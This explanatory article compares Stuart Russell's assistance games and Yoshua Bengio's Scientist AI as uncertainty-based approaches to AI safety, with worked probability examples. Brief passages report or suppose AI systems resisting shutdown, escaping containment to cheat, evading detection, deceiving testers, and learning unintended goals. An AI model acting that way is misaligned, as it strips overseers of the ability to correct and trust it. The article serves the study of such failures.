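# Uncertainty About Human Objectives and Uncertainty About the World in Safe AI Design

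## Two safety designs built on uncertainty

Assistance games and Scientist AI are two proposals for making highly capable AI safe. Both depend on uncertainty, because the system assigns probabilities to several possibilities where a conventional design would settle on one. In an assistance game, a machine serves a person without being certain what that person wants. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has developed this idea since the mid-2010s with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others. Scientist AI has no goals of its own and estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true. It comes from Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, and LawZero, the non-profit he set up in Montreal.

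"Uncertainty" means something different in each design. *Objective uncertainty* is an agent's probability distribution P(θ) over what the human it serves wants. *Theory uncertainty* is a probability distribution P(τ) over explanations of how the world works. A cleaning robot might know what bleach does to a carpet but not whether the owner minds, or it might know that the owner minds but not whether this bleach fades this carpet.

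### The worry both designs start from

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model". A person specifies an objective, such as winning a chess game or getting to the airport, and the machine works out how to achieve it. He discussed the problem with this approach again in an October 2026 interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the interview, includes his example of a robot that can only roll around a laboratory. That robot can take "go to the lift" literally because people can foresee most of what might follow. They can't count on doing so when a machine works outside the laboratory and has many more actions open to it.

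Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then touched his food. Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* notes that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the same warning about machines in 1960. Russell thinks that stating the objective more carefully does not help much. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), his reason is that nobody can list every goal, exception and caveat with the right weight on each, or even know what the right ones are.

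*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small error in an AI's objective may have large effects. Let A be what people really want and B the approximation that somebody wrote down. Increasing B improves A at first, because the two go together in ordinary circumstances, but past some point further gains in B make A worse. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. A better optimiser therefore does more damage with the same slightly wrong objective. The paper's extreme case is an AI with the goal of reducing deadly diseases, which could reach a perfect score by eliminating all life.

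A machine that treats its objective as complete and correct has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, whatever the objective is, so they may not be able to stop it in time. Russell's example is a robot sent for coffee. Even without a survival instinct, it has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

For a long time this argument rested almost entirely on theory, but by late 2026 there was more evidence for it. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents from that year in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated toward goals that nobody had specified. OpenAI scrapped a model, planned for release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive. These cases make the worry hard to dismiss, but they don't establish the cause. An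 agent can misbehave because its objective was wrong, because training gave it a different objective from the intended one, or because it picked up bad habits from human text. Russell and Bengio emphasize different causes, so their designs differ.

### Agents, utility and probability

An *agent* observes its surroundings and acts in them to achieve goals. Agency comes in degrees, so a brilliant planner that cannot affect anything has very little agency.

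*Utility* is a number that measures how desirable a situation is to someone. The *expected value* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A bet with an even chance of +4 or −2 has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1. A rational agent, in the textbook sense, picks the action with the highest expected value.

The probabilities have to come from somewhere. A *prior* is the set of probabilities that a learner holds before seeing some piece of evidence, and a *posterior* is the set it holds afterwards. *Bayes' rule* leads from one to the other:

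P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

A hypothesis gains probability to the extent that it made the evidence likely. Suppose a household robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to its owner preferring coffee and 0.5 to the owner preferring tea. A coffee lover makes coffee on 80% of mornings and a tea lover on 20%. After the robot sees the owner make coffee, the prior times the likelihood is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the coffee hypothesis and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the tea hypothesis, so the posterior for coffee is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. A second morning of coffee raises it to about 0.94. More mornings of coffee would bring it closer to 1, but it would never reach 1.

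The owner's taste is a *latent variable*, meaning that the robot never observes it directly and infers it from the owner's behaviour, which that taste helps to explain. A scientific theory can also be a latent variable, inferred from measurements rather than behaviour. The arithmetic is the same for P(θ) and P(τ), which is one reason people treat the two programmes as one.

### Russell's answer: an objective the machine does not know

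Russell keeps the agent and keeps the idea of an objective. He changes who knows it. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) rests on three principles, which the You On AI Field Guide's *Stuart Russell* lists:

1. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

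(An earlier version, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, had "values" where the book has "preferences".)

Under the first principle, the robot's aim is always to get the human whatever the human wants. A robot that watches its owner every morning should learn that the owner wants coffee, but it should not come to want coffee for itself. As it watches, it updates its estimate of what the human wants, though Russell adds that it may never become completely certain.

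Another flaw of plain observation is that a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible may be a poor teacher. It would be better to show the robot where the spare beans are, and the robot might ask what the steam button does. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues therefore turned the problem into a two-player game in which the human and the machine share the human's payoff, but only the human knows what it is. They called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and most people now call it an assistance game.

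Russell expects most of this design's safety to come from the second principle. A machine that knows it may be wrong about the objective can gain from being corrected and, under certain conditions, from letting people switch it off. He calls his larger goal *provably beneficial AI*, meaning a design that can be proved, under stated assumptions, to leave people better off. So far he claims this only for simple cases, and he describes the assumptions as "reasonable (if not strictly true)".

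It also explains a remark by Russell that might otherwise sound like giving up. In the October 2026 interview, as InternetUA reports it, he called perfect alignment with human goals unattainable and regretted introducing the term "alignment" in 2014, because people had taken it to mean building a machine that knows exactly what they want. An assistance game assumes that no machine will have that knowledge.

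### Bengio's answer: a predictor with no objective

Bengio doubts that the objective is the only weak point. He and his colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The reward was correct, since the agent received it if and only if it took the coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It had learned a different goal that fit the training data equally well.

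Russell's three principles define the problem a machine should solve, but they do not guarantee that a particular training process will produce a machine that solves it. A neural network trained on assistance games could in principle go wrong as the coin collector did.

Bengio sees a further difficulty in how language models are trained. They first learn to imitate human text, which may teach them human drives such as self-preservation, and are then rewarded for answers that people like. He proposes to stop training the system to act at all. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares today's models to an actor who imitates or pleases people, and Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one. The design centres on a Predictor, which assigns a probability to a statement in a given context. LawZero describes agency as depending on affordances (the actions open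 to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and hopes to limit the first two while developing the third.

Scientists could still ask such a system which hypotheses fit their data. It could also serve as a *guardrail* for another AI that does act, estimating the chance that a proposed action causes harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

Machines that only answer questions, usually called "oracle AI", are an old idea in AI safety, and Russell was sceptical of them well before LawZero existed. He objected that no one had yet invented a firewall that could contain ordinary humans, let alone a superintelligence. This is a good objection to confining a machine that already has preferences, but it has less force against Scientist AI, which is meant to be trained so that it is very unlikely to develop them. Whether the training can achieve this is a separate question. Russell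 also argued that building an oracle means giving up on superintelligent robots, which still applies to the Predictor on its own.

The two programmes are closer than this suggests. In section 2.4.7 of their paper, Bengio and colleagues say Scientist AI should escape Goodhart's law by staying suitably uncertain about how the world works, "including human intentions", and acting only conservatively given that uncertainty. They note that the general approach is not new and cite a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, and a 2017 paper by Smitha Milli, Russell and colleagues on whether robots should be obedient. They therefore treat assistance-game work as a forerunner, and count what people want among the things a world model can be unsure about. In their view, an efficient way of doing the Bayesian calculations is still missing.

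### Where the programmes stood in late 2026

Several research groups work on assistance games, including the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, which Russell co-founded. The main obstacle has been computation, since an optimal assistant has to plan over everything it might come to believe about the person. Researchers still largely consider the general problem intractable, according to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac of Princeton. The paper identifies a special class of games that a fast procedure solves exactly, and tests the procedure on a simple block-building task. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a variant in which the human and the assistant meet repeatedly. These results are progress, but they are still a long way from a general-purpose assistant.

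Russell was still making the case publicly that November. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he proposed that AI systems remain uncertain about their goals and, when they lack information, put humanity's interests ahead of the individual user's. Prioritizing humanity over the user goes beyond the basic assistance game, which has only one human.

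Bengio launched LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero had roughly 40 staff when Patriquin visited for *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026), and its immediate goal was a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to CAD $300 million.

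The theory was at an earlier stage than the budget might suggest. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that is dangerous even behind its guardrail. The result covers dangers that arise inside the Predictor, but not deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. One essential step is rewriting the training text so that "someone said X" stays separate from "X is true". The paper lists requirements for this step but gives no finished algorithm. By that July, LawZero had published something closer to a specification with a proof than to a working system.

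### The reservoir and the river

The designs are easier to compare with a made-up example. An AI runs a water plant and can flush a reservoir with a new cleaning agent. The water then drains into a river.

The cleaning agent either breaks down harmlessly (theory τ1, probability 0.9) or kills the river's fish (theory τ2, probability 0.1). The plant's operator either cares only about the plant's output (θA, probability 0.6) or cares about the fish as well (θB, probability 0.4). The chemistry of the cleaning agent has nothing to do with the operator's preferences, so the two questions are independent and the probability of each combination is the product of the separate probabilities.

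Flushing is worth +10 to the operator unless the fish die and the operator is θB, in which case it is worth −100. Not flushing is worth 0.

| Theory | Operator | Probability | Value of flushing | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ1, harmless | θA, output only | 0.54 | +10 | +5.4 |
| τ1, harmless | θB, also the fish | 0.36 | +10 | +3.6 |
| τ2, fish die | θA, output only | 0.06 | +10 | +0.6 |
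| τ2, fish die | θB, also the fish | 0.04 | −100 | −4.0 |

The last column adds up to 5.6, which is the expected value of flushing at once. This is more than 0, so an agent that maximises expected value on these numbers opens the valves.

It does this after including both kinds of uncertainty in its expected-value calculation. Its probabilities are correct and it has overlooked nothing, yet it accepts a 10% chance of killing the fish and a 4% chance of doing something the operator would regard as a disaster. To be safer, a design has to do more with its uncertainty than average over it. The machine in an assistance game can ask the operator, who knows whether the fish matter to them but may know nothing about the chemistry. A Scientist AI guardrail can estimate the chance that the fish die and block the flush because of that risk, whether or not this operator would have minded.

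## How an assistance game learns what a person wants

Asking the operator is only one of the water-plant machine's options. It could also flush at once, or wait and watch how the operator treats the river on an ordinary day, and it needs some way to tell which of these is best. An assistance game supplies one. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between one human and one robot with the following parts. (Games with several humans raise problems of their own.)

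| Symbol | Meaning | At the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world. Both players see the current state s. | Reservoir level, valve positions |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | The actions open to the human and to the robot | The operator opens outlets and answers questions; the machine flushes, asks or waits |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | A flush has a 10% chance of killing the fish |
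| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ. Only the human sees the true one. | θA (output only) and θB (also the fish) |
| r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The reward that both players receive | +10, −100 or 0 |
| P₀ | The prior over starting states and θ, which both players know | 0.6 for θA, 0.4 for θB |
| γ | A discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards | How much a day's delay matters |

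The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. At each step, the players choose their actions, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. T then determines the next state. Both players try to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on.

The human and the robot share a payoff, which is higher when the robot knows θ. This gives the robot a reason to find out θ and the human a reason to tell it, so the designer doesn't have to add a bonus for asking questions or explaining things.

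Only θ is hidden from the robot. The chemistry of the cleaning agent appears in T as a fixed 10% chance that applies anew at each flush. The robot can therefore learn about its operator, but the basic game has no variable through which it could learn about the cleaning agent.

### One round at the water plant

To learn from what the operator does, the machine needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Boltzmann model:

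P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward that a person with parameter θ can expect after taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to that person. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best action. In between, the odds of picking one action over another grow exponentially with the difference in their expected reward. With β = 1, a person is about 2.7 times as likely to pick an action that is one unit better than another, and about 7.4 times as likely if it is two units better.

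Suppose that every morning the operator opens either a fast outlet, which stirs up silt and harms a few fish, or a slow one. For θA the fast outlet is worth 2 and the slow one 1. For θB the fast outlet is worth −1 and the slow one 1. Let β = 1. The model then gives these probabilities of opening the slow outlet:

- for θA, e¹ / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.27
- for θB, e¹ / (e⁻¹ + e¹) ≈ 0.88

One morning the machine sees the operator open the slow outlet. By Bayes' rule, the probability of θB rises from 0.4 to

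0.4 × 0.88 / (0.4 × 0.88 + 0.6 × 0.27) ≈ 0.69

The machine now has to decide what to do about the flush. Flushing is worth 10 if the operator is θA. If the operator is θB, it is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1 on average. If p is the probability of θB, the expected value of flushing is 10 − 11p. That was 5.6 before the machine observed anything and is about 2.5 now, so flushing is still better than leaving the valves shut.

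Asking the operator may be better than flushing now or watching for another morning. Suppose the operator answers truthfully and each interruption lowers the payoff by 0.5. If the operator is θB, the answer prevents a flush worth −1, so the answer is worth p, the probability of θB. At the start p was 0.4, less than 0.5, so the machine would have flushed without asking. After one slow morning p is 0.69, so the machine asks. Watching for another morning would be worth nothing at this point, because flushing would still be better than not flushing whichever outlet the operator opened.

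After three slow mornings, p is about 0.96 and the expected value of flushing is below zero, so the machine leaves the valves shut. It doesn't ask either, because a 4% chance of gaining 10 is no longer worth the interruption.

So the machine asks the operator when an answer is likely enough to change a decision that matters, without needing a rule that tells it to. Asking doesn't necessarily make the plant safer. If the operator replies that the fish don't matter, the machine flushes, and the chance of a dead river is still 10%.

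How well the robot learns depends on the choice model. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) reports that a robot can be worse than no help at all if it ignores the fact that a person is still learning their own preferences. The value of β also matters. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot did best when it assumed the human was moderately reliable. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from it, while one that assumes perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many values of θ that predict the same actions.

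### Why the exact solution is expensive

The calculation above looked one decision ahead. Solving the whole game means finding the best pair of *policies*, which are rules for choosing a player's next action based on what that player has seen so far. The general algorithms for teams whose members each hold private information can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

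Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier than this, because the human's only private information is θ. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Before each move, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "open the fast outlet if you are θA and the slow one if you are θB". The coordinator is then a single agent acting without seeing the full state, so it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a well-studied problem. The hidden states are pairs of a world state and a θ. The robot can therefore play optimally using only the current state and its posterior over θ, without remembering the whole history.

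POMDPs are still hard to solve, because the number of posteriors that a complete plan must cover multiplies with each new observation. The coordinator also has more options than the human has actions, because it picks a rule that gives the human an action for each possible value of θ. With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules for one move.

The proof also assumes that the two players can agree on their policies before the human learns θ, which the paper containing the proof describes as clearly infeasible with real people. A common alternative is to fix a model of the human and look for the robot's best response to it. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) shows that this problem is itself a POMDP, with the robot as the only agent. But a human whose policy is fixed can't adapt to the robot, and so has no reason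 to teach it.

### Why people gain by teaching

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show the value of teaching. A woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each, and the game ends.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only the value of her own output, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that expects people to do this concludes that θ is below one half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own output is worth 1. The robot concludes that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more. Making one of each is the better choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly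 0.45 to 0.55.

A robot that assumes its user is an expert simply doing the task will therefore misread a user who has noticed that the robot is learning. The same team tested this with a robot that had to learn which parts of a grid were valuable. An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstration also visited the second-best area. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better on every measure after the teaching demonstrations.

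The teacher in that experiment was an algorithm. Real people might find teaching hard because they have to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) suggests that for complicated robots an ordinary demonstration could be easier to give. Teaching also depends on the human and the robot agreeing on what the human's actions mean. In a related game, Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, found that purely communicative human actions can make learning optimal, but that the results can be arbitrarily bad when the robot misinterprets those actions.

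### Learning the reward first and optimising it afterwards

In a simpler plan, the machine first learns a reward function from human data and then maximises it. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* describes a naive version that people in AI safety once considered, which was to infer human values from a huge record of behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximise the result. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, has the same two stages. It fits a reward model to people's judgements of answers and then trains the chatbot to score well on it.

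The office-supplies game also has two stages, and it shows how uncertainty affects a robot's behaviour once learning stops. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, once the robot can expect no more information about θ, its best policy is to maximise reward for the average θ in its posterior. Two robots with the same average will therefore behave identically, even if one is nearly certain about θ and the other is very uncertain. So uncertainty gives a robot a reason to hold back or ask only while it still expects to learn something.

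In an assistance game, the assistant can keep learning what the person wants for as long as it acts. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* reports that Shah and colleagues showed such an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning. The water plant example suggests why. While the operator is at lunch, the machine can fill a dosing tank that it will need whatever the operator's answer is, and delay the flush until it has asked. A system with a separate learning stage has to choose its questions before it knows which answers will matter. Its designers could reduce this disadvantage by having it alternate between learning and acting, but the more often it alternates, the closer it comes to an assistance game and the computation that requires.

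### AssistanceZero

For years those difficulties kept assistance games very small, with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The human sees the blueprint of a house, but the assistant doesn't. Both can move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells and place or break different types of blocks, giving over 20,000 possible actions. The pair earns +1 for a correct block and −1 for a wrong one. Some jobs, such as digging the foundation, require little knowledge of the blueprint, while adding decorations requires a lot.

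The team first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The basic version built about 0% of the house. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. The best modified version built 7%, partly because the researchers rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, since that reward may give the assistant an incentive to stop the human from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

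AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's network suggests moves and evaluates positions. AssistanceZero's network also predicts what the human will do next and, for every cell, how likely each type of block is to belong there. The search uses these predictions to find the action that is best on average. The block probabilities serve as P(θ), but they are a learned approximation and are not guaranteed to match the result of Bayes' rule.

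The system also needed a model of the human to train with. The researchers recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight models. Models that only maximised reward, including one that approximated Boltzmann choice, predicted real people badly and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation of the recorded players with some planning.

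Laidlaw and colleagues then compared the result with two assistants that they trained in the way companies train language models. "Pretraining" learned to predict a builder's actions from 10,000 simulated episodes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) went on to imitate a skilled human assistant. All three worked with the same simulated human:

| Assistant | Share of house it built | Blocks the human placed or broke |
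|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Pretraining | 2.3% | 240 |
| SFT | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

They also ran a study with 16 people. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four times in a random order: alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, the SFT assistant averaged 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and a player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest itself.

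This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully while unsure which of an astronomical number of goals is the right one. It is weaker evidence that assistance games beat current training methods. The comparison didn't go beyond SFT, because the researchers couldn't easily apply RLHF to a task in which a single step to the left is hard to judge, and the SFT assistant had at most a few hours of sessions to imitate. The assistant also couldn't ask questions. It could only build, break, move or do nothing, so its uncertainty showed in hesitation and in how it responded to corrections. The study measured helpfulness, not whether such an assistant would let people switch it off.

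### Guarantees in 2026, and what they assume

AssistanceZero works in practice, but there is no proof that it comes close to optimal play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives proofs for a repeated version of the game. In each of T rounds, the human acts on a preference θ, which may change between rounds. The assistant sees the action and responds, then both receive a reward.

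The paper measures *assistance regret*, which is how far the human and assistant fall short of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned with hindsight. Total regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, and halving it takes roughly 16 times as many rounds. If they start with a shared codebook that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, total regret grows like √T and halving the average takes four times as many rounds. No fast algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction than 1 − 1/e unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

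These results assume finite sets of possible preferences and actions, and an assistant that sees the reward after each round, which a real assistant often can't. The preferences may change, but not in response to anything that happens in the game. The most demanding assumption is that the human runs an algorithm too. In every round, the human works out which pair of policies a central planner would choose given all past preferences, then follows the human's policy from that pair, which few people would do. The guarantee also concerns total reward, so it does little to rule out a rare disaster of the kind that matters under θB.

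Lazarski and Fernández Fisac look at how much a robot can learn from a single action. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks. The person wants either an L, which is three blocks high with one at the side, or another shape for which the next block must go at the side. Someone building the L could put the next block in either place. The robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for the other shape and assumes that the person is perfectly rational but takes no account of the robot. When the person puts a block at the side, the probability rises to

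0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33

The robot still assigns the L a higher probability, so it completes the L by putting a block on top. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have completed the L by adding one at the side. So no move available to the person at that point leads to the shape they want. The paper calls this an "inference ceiling", and assuming that the person is more rational doesn't raise it.

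A person can teach the robot which shape to build by where they place a block. Someone who wants the L and knows how the robot reasons will put the next block on top, since that can only mean an L. A robot that expects this will take a block at the side as a sign that the person wants the other shape, and will build the right one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's procedure needs only one round of this reasoning from the person and one from the robot to solve its special class of games.

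The class requires that both players can independently work out the same unambiguous match between goals and actions. Some researchers object that a robot which expects teaching will make mistakes with people who aren't teaching. One reply is that it will at least respond more to what people do. The method also can't identify every goal in one step when there are more goals than distinguishable actions, as in the Minecraft game, which has about 20,000 actions and 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

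### The distance to general-purpose models

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train a language model in an assistance game, but leave this to future work. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a written description of a task that only the user sees. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained over whole conversations would gain by asking about whatever the user had left out. It would have less to gain from merely seeming helpful, because the judge would assess its work against the real task.

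One weakness of the sketch is that its judge relies on a written description, and Russell doubts that anyone can write down everything a person wants. Training on many varied tasks might teach a model to look for wishes people leave unsaid, but this set-up would never reward it for finding one that the description omits. Like the coin collector, a network could also do well in training for the wrong reasons, asking good questions without representing anything like P(θ) internally.

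Researchers have also used more direct methods to get language models to ask questions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts an agent to rate from 0 to 1 how much a request leaves open, and to ask for clarification if the rating reaches a threshold. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a model to weigh costs specified in the prompt, so that the same model can ask more or less readily depending on the situation. This second method is closer to an assistance game, in which the value of a question depends on what is at stake. An agent with a fixed threshold would ask about the font of a memo as readily as about an equally unclear request with more at stake.

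A model's estimate of its own uncertainty also may not be reliable enough to decide when it should ask. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested models, including the now fairly old GPT-4.1, on instructions that could refer to more than one puzzle piece. The models asked more often as the instructions became more ambiguous, and their questions nearly always named the piece causing the confusion. But their stated uncertainty only weakly predicted when they would place the wrong piece.

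## How Scientist AI learns explanations of the world

In the assistance game at the water plant, nothing the machine observed could change the 10% chance that a flush would kill the fish. Scientist AI is a design for working out such probabilities from evidence. Most of the available evidence is text, and a lot of what people write is false.

### From text to records

Raw text teaches a network human errors as well as human drives, and the network will repeat those errors as confidently as the people who made them. But Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scientist AI* that even a false sentence is evidence of something true, namely that somebody wrote it.

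*Contextualization* rewrites statements in the training data as records of who made them. Suppose a flat-earth society's website contains the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model learns that these words tend to follow one another. Contextualization instead turns the sentence into "a flat-earth society stated on its website in 2025 that the Earth is flat", and the system treats this record as observed. Whether the Earth is flat becomes a latent variable that the system has to infer.

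By Bayes' rule, the record supports the claim only to the extent that the society was more likely to publish it if it were true than if it were false. A flat-earth society would publish it either way, so the record hardly changes the claim's probability. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with copies of the sentence. A system trained on contextualized data would learn more about the people who post such things, but would not necessarily assign the claim a higher probability.

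Each record of this kind, which LawZero calls a *communication act*, includes the source, place and date, so the system can learn which sources are reliable. The plain factual form is only for direct measurements, the output of executed programs, and proven statements. A textbook's account of an accepted theory is still a communication act, so the system can doubt the scientific consensus. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* also gives the examples of "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, and "Red is the best color", which expresses a preference. The system can learn from both as things that people said. It treats moral claims such as "torture is wrong" the same way, and Bengio and colleagues don't guarantee that it will arrive at moral truth, if there is such a thing.

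One objection is that outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly every record will be a communication act, so the system may never learn to use the factual form properly. In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues therefore also require that whenever a record asserts a claim, the claim's truth must be among the latent variables the system uses to explain the record. They expect these variables to prove useful because one fact can explain many records. If a chemical is poisonous, that explains laboratory reports, warning labels and complaints from anglers in several languages. They present this as an assumption that still needs testing.

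### From records to predictions

A theory, in this design, is a causal model. It specifies how the truth of each statement depends on its causes, with some room for chance. The prior favours short theories:

P(τ) ∝ 2^(−L(τ))

Here L(τ) is the length of the theory in bits, so each extra bit halves its prior probability, and ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues used this to argue against theories that contain a hidden agenda, because the agenda would take many more than ten bits to write down and wouldn't help explain the data. Length depends on the language the theories are written in, and they left the choice of language open.

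Given the data D, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior over theories, P(τ | D). To answer a question, the system averages the predictions of all the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, τ) × P(τ | D)

The sum runs over the theories τ. At the water plant, y could be "the fish die" and x "the plant flushes the reservoir". (This version of the formula assumes that x isn't itself evidence about which theory is right.)

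The example so far has simply assumed probabilities of 0.9 for τ1, on which the cleaning agent breaks down harmlessly, and 0.1 for τ2, on which it kills the fish. Here is one way they could arise. Suppose τ2 takes two more bits to state, because it involves a poisonous by-product that τ1 does without. The priors are then 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose also that the data include one test in a tank, which the fish survived. This had a probability of 0.9 if τ1 is true, since fish sometimes die in tanks anyway, and 0.4 if τ2 is true, since the dose was low. The posterior for τ1 is

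0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9

The chance that a flush kills the fish is therefore 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A system that kept only the most probable theory would put it at 0. Bengio and colleagues think ordinary training encourages this overconfidence because it does not penalize a network for committing to one explanation when several fit the data equally well.

The probability of 0.1 is the same as in the assistance game, but there each flush carried a separate risk, so ten flushes would kill the fish with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. With τ1 and τ2, the chemistry is the same every time, so ten flushes kill the fish with a probability of only 0.1. If the fish survive the first flush, the other nine carry no risk.

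### The Predictor and the Explainer

Nobody can list every possible theory, so a real system has to approximate the sum. The 2025 design divided this work between a *world model*, which generates theories in proportion to their posterior probability, and an *inference machine*, a neural network that answers questions. Bengio and colleagues reasoned that it is much easier to describe how something works than to answer questions about it. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, but playing the game well takes a large network. The world model could therefore generate as many practice examples as the inference machine needed. With more computing power, the answers should come closer to the correct average, even without more data.

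The Scientist AI proposal would build the world model with *GFlowNets*, which are networks trained to produce objects with probabilities proportional to a score. Here the objects are theories, and each theory's score is its prior probability times the likelihood of the data under that theory. This avoids calculating P(D), the overall probability of the data in Bayes' rule, which would require adding up that product for every theory.

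By 2026 the division of labour had changed. In the newer version, the *Predictor* supplies all the probabilities, and the *Explainer* only proposes hidden causes for it to consider. (Fornasiere and colleagues call them the estimator and the generator.) The Predictor can answer a question immediately, which Bengio and colleagues compare to human intuition. It can also work more slowly:

1. The Explainer proposes statements that bear on the question, such as "the cleaning agent forms a poison in river water".
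2. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is, and the system draws "true" or "false" at random with those probabilities.
3. The Predictor estimates the chance that the fish die, given the results of the draw.
4. The system repeats this, often with other sets of statements, and averages the answers.

If the poison has a probability of 0.1, that statement will be true in about one draw in ten, so the average will be close to 0.1.

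LawZero gives the example of asking the Predictor whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor might return a probability of 0.05. Language models also calculate probabilities, but for the next piece of text, so they can give a true sentence a low probability just because there are many other ways of saying the same thing.

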